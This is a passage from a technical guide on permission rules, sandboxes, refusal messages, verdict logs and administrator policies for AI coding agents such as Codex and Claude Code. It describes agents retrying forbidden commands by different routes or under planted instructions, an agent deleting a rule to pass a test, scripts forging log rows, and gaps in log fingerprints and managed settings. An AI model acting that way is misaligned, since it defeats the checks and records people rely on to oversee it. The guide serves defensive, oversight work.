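The first three survivors show which tests were missing. The gate they came from had just passed all 61 of its main test cases twice, once with declared targets and once without.

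The fourth survivor reveals a different weakness, which is that the score depends on the files in the test folder. When Jing deleted one decoy file, the score rose from 92% to 94%, although neither the gate nor the tests had changed. Jing had earlier compared two scores from folders in different states, which produced a misleading difference of two percentage points. A team should therefore restore the same files before every test run, or its results may change for reasons unrelated to the rules.

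The altered versions can also become outdated when the gate's code changes. An alteration may no longer affect the part it was meant to damage, yet still produce a believable score. Jing's test program stores a fingerprint of the code and stops if the code no longer matches it.

A score of 92% means that the tests caught 46 of the 50 changes Jing chose to make to the rules. It doesn't measure how often the gate makes the right decision. A second person could make the exercise more useful by damaging the rules without telling their author how.

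For a rule set as short as Ana's, a simple version takes little effort. A script can delete each rule in turn, or move it to a different tier, and run the tests after each change. This would show that rules 4, 12 and 15 have no test.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

If the agent receives only the message "command forbidden", it doesn't know whether to correct the spelling, try another program or give up. A better message gives the reason and another way to continue:

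| Rule | Message |
|---|---|
| 8 | You can only delete or move files in the project. Give the user the path. |
| 10 | This file contains passwords. Use `.env.example` to find the names of the settings. |
| 11 | Leave the commit on this branch. The user will review and push it. |
| 13 | Run `npm run build` and report the result. The user will deploy the site. |

The alternative suggested by a forbidden rule needs as much care as the ban. An example in OpenAI's administrator guide, *Managed configuration*, forbids `rm` and recommends `git clean -fd`, which deletes untracked files and folders except those Git has been told to ignore. Git has no copy of the deleted files, so the alternative could do more damage than the deletion it replaces. A simple precaution is to have the tests check every recommended command against the rules. Ana's rules would send `npm run build` to the copy tier, so the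 message recommending it passes.

According to Anthropic, when Claude Code asks for approval, the user can also choose "No" and add a comment, which the model receives as the reason for the refusal before it continues. Without a comment, Claude Code normally stops the agent's turn, so briefly saying what to do instead can save the user from having to start the agent again.

Some agents propose the same command again after a refusal. Yan calls this a "stubbornness loop" and attributes it to small models that misread the refusal. The command's syntax is correct, so the model finds nothing to fix and tries again. Yan recommends telling the model at the start that a checker enforces limits and that it should change its plan after a policy error. Yan's prototype used a model with only about 26 million parameters, so larger models may loop less often.

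The harness can guarantee that a loop of refused commands ends, which a prompt can't do. It can count refusals and ask the user after a few, as Claude Code's automatic mode does. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that repeatedly try to repair their own code. After three attempts, the system stops and a person takes over.

An agent that proposes the same command three times is probably confused, but one that proposes three different ways to do the same forbidden thing may be following a planted instruction or just trying too hard to finish its task. Ana should check what that second agent has been reading before she lets it continue.

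### Reviewing old permissions

Rule sets tend to grow, because each saved approval adds a permission and nothing removes it automatically. In Claude Code, the `/permissions` command lists all the rules and their source files, and a user can delete a rule while the agent is working. In Codex, saved approvals go into `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, where a user might also write rules by hand, so hasty approvals can get mixed in with deliberate rules.

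For each permission, Ana can check whether the agent still uses it, whether a narrower rule would be enough, and whether it removes the sandbox. The last check is especially important in Codex, where every saved approval removes the sandbox.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people rarely carry out such reviews. Madatha collected 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public projects on GitHub. Of these, 58% had never changed since being added. This is partly because many were new, but even adjusted for age, the agent files changed less often than the files that control automatic builds in the same projects (0.4 against 0.6 changes a month). About 10% of the agent files were exact copies of files in unrelated projects.

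Most such files contain written instructions for the agent, and a user's saved approvals usually aren't public, so the figures don't measure how people maintain command rules. They suggest that many developers copy a file once and don't update it.

Bans need reviewing too, but it is harder to tell when one is obsolete. Madatha's system links each banned pattern to the type of attack that prompted it. For example, the ban on passing a downloaded script straight to a shell cites the 2021 attack on Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover. A maintainer who knows why a ban was added can judge whether the danger still exists.

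Changes to the project can also make a rule outdated. Rule 13 refers to a script called `deploy`. If a colleague adds another script that uploads the site, no rule will cover it, so it will go to the copy tier. The sandbox should then block the upload, but Ana would rather have a clear refusal, so she should check the rules whenever someone changes the list of scripts in `package.json`.

### A log of verdicts

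A log can show Ana which rules the agent actually encounters. A useful entry contains the command, the verdict and enough context to explain it:

```
time       14:02:11
folder     /home/ana/shop
command    git status && git push origin main
tier       forbidden
reason     rule 11
rules      version 8c1f
```

For the copy tier, the entry should also record whether the system applied or discarded the changes. The last line identifies the exact rules that produced the verdict. Jing stores a similar fingerprint with each result, so results from different versions of the gate don't get mixed up.

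Suppose a month's log shows that the agent used `git show`, which displays an earlier commit, 140 times, and that the fallback sent it to the copy tier each time. Ana can add the command to rule 2 so that it no longer needs a copy. If rule 12 never matched anything, she can leave it alone, because a ban on commands the agent doesn't need won't hinder its work. A permission that nobody has used for months is a better candidate for removal.

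Before changing the rules, Ana can also run last month's commands from the log through the old and new versions and look at every verdict that differs. This is safer than relying on her expectations. Jing wrote down a prediction before each change to the gate, and five of these predictions were false. In one case, Jing expected a looser rule to let harmless scripts through, but it changed none of the verdicts in the main tests.

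In a company, security staff may need the log as well. OpenAI says that ordinary security software records that a program started or a file changed, but not why. Its staff therefore use Codex logs that include the user's request, approval decisions and tool results. When another system raises an alarm, an AI tool examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to measure how often the sandbox blocks a connection or causes a prompt.

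Logs can contain secrets, because people sometimes put passwords in prompts or commands. OpenAI's guide for administrators advises against recording the text of prompts unless company policy explicitly allows it, but the settings OpenAI published for its own staff do record it. A team that records prompts has to protect the log as carefully as the passwords it might contain.

### Keeping the agent out of the rules and logs

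An agent that can edit the rules can give itself any permission, even by accident. For instance, if Ana asks it to fix a rule's failing test, the easiest fix would be to delete the rule.

The rule file should be outside the project. If the team keeps it with the code, a command could change the rule file in the disposable copy, and the system could then transfer that change to the real files along with the rest. To prevent this, the transfer step has to leave out the rule file, and the checker should load only a version that a person has approved.

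The log needs the same protection. One script erased Jing's results file, and another added a forged row when the gate was off. Jing later added a program that saves the file before each test run and restores it afterwards, but warns that this is no real barrier while the scripts can still write to the file.

Digital fingerprints give a log only limited protection. In Madatha's system, each log line includes a fingerprint of its own content, so a careless edit is easy to detect. But the published checking routine examines each line separately, so it apparently would not detect a missing line. Someone who can write to the log could also add a false line with a correct fingerprint.

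The system protects its list of installed agent files with a secret key, but by default any program running under the same user account can read the key, so Madatha claims only that this protection detects accidental damage. Protecting against a hostile program requires sending the log to another account or computer as the agent works. Codex can export its logs to a central service, which makes this fairly easy for a company.

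### Rules that users cannot loosen

An administrator may want some bans to apply to every developer, including those who would rather not have them. Under the strictest-match scheme, the administrator can simply add these bans to the developers' own rules.

If the administrator forbids `npm install`, Ana's rule 5 no longer has any effect. But she could still put a command in the run tier if no administrator rule covers it. The administrator's fallback wouldn't stop her, because a fallback applies only when no rule matches. To prevent this, the administrator has to write a rule that covers the command or stop users from adding permissions.

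In Codex, administrators put their rules in a file called `requirements.toml`:

```toml
[rules]
prefix_rules = [
  { pattern = [{ token = "git" }, { token = "push" }], decision = "forbidden", justification = "Leave the commit for the user to push." },
]
```

Each rule in an administrator's file must state its decision, which can be `prompt` or `forbidden` but never `allow`. This prevents an administrator from accidentally permitting a command by leaving out the field, as a user can in an ordinary rule file. The administrator's file can also block the `--yolo` setting, which removes the sandbox and the approval prompts, by restricting which sandbox modes developers can use.

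One of OpenAI's example rules requires approval for any command that starts with `bash`, `sh` or `zsh`. Since Codex splits simple scripts before applying its rules, this rule would presumably send only complicated scripts to a person, including those that might contain a banned command. Developers whose agents write a lot of complicated scripts would get many approval prompts.

Codex can fetch an administrator's rules from OpenAI's servers when the user signs in with a business account. As of June 2026, if the fetch failed and the computer had no valid saved copy, Codex continued without those rules. A company that depends on a ban should also install it as a local file, in `/etc/codex` on Linux or a Mac. Codex uses the local file to fill in anything the online rules haven't set.

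Administrators should also avoid confusing requirements with managed defaults. Defaults apply each time Codex starts, but the user can change them during the session.

Claude Code has a similar file, `managed-settings.json`, in a system folder:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
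}
```

No user or project setting can override the ban on `git push`. The next setting turns off the mode that skips approval prompts. The last makes Claude Code ignore the permission rules in user and project files, so developers can't allow additional commands. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* suggests that Claude Code then ignores a project's own bans too, so the administrator should copy any important ones into the managed file first.

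Claude Code users can install extensions called mods, some of which can approve tool requests. Anthropic says that such a mod can override a deny rule if the computer has no managed settings and the user hasn't signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. With managed settings, the deny rule still applies by default.

Mistakes in the managed file can also disable a policy. If one rule is invalid, Claude Code skips it, shows a warning and applies the others, so a ban made invalid by a typing error has no effect until someone reads the warning and corrects it. Some settings fail closed instead. An invalid list of approved tool servers, for example, counts as an empty list, so no tool server can connect. If the file isn't valid JSON, perhaps because of a missing comma, Claude Code reports the error and applies none of the file's settings.

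A policy can also fail to apply because another one has replaced it. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranking source of managed settings it finds. If a company has set a single option through Anthropic's website, Claude Code ignores nearly everything in the settings file on the computer. It doesn't warn about this, although the `/status` command lists the sources it skipped. Before distributing a policy, administrators should run `/status` on one computer, then try a harmless command that the policy ought to refuse.

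Developers can get around even a correct policy. A developer with administrator rights can edit the policy file, so some companies use software that regularly reinstalls it. A developer can also use a different coding agent, since Anthropic's managed settings apply only to Claude Code. A ban on pushing to the main branch is therefore harder to avoid if it is set on the Git server, which can reject the push whichever program sends it.
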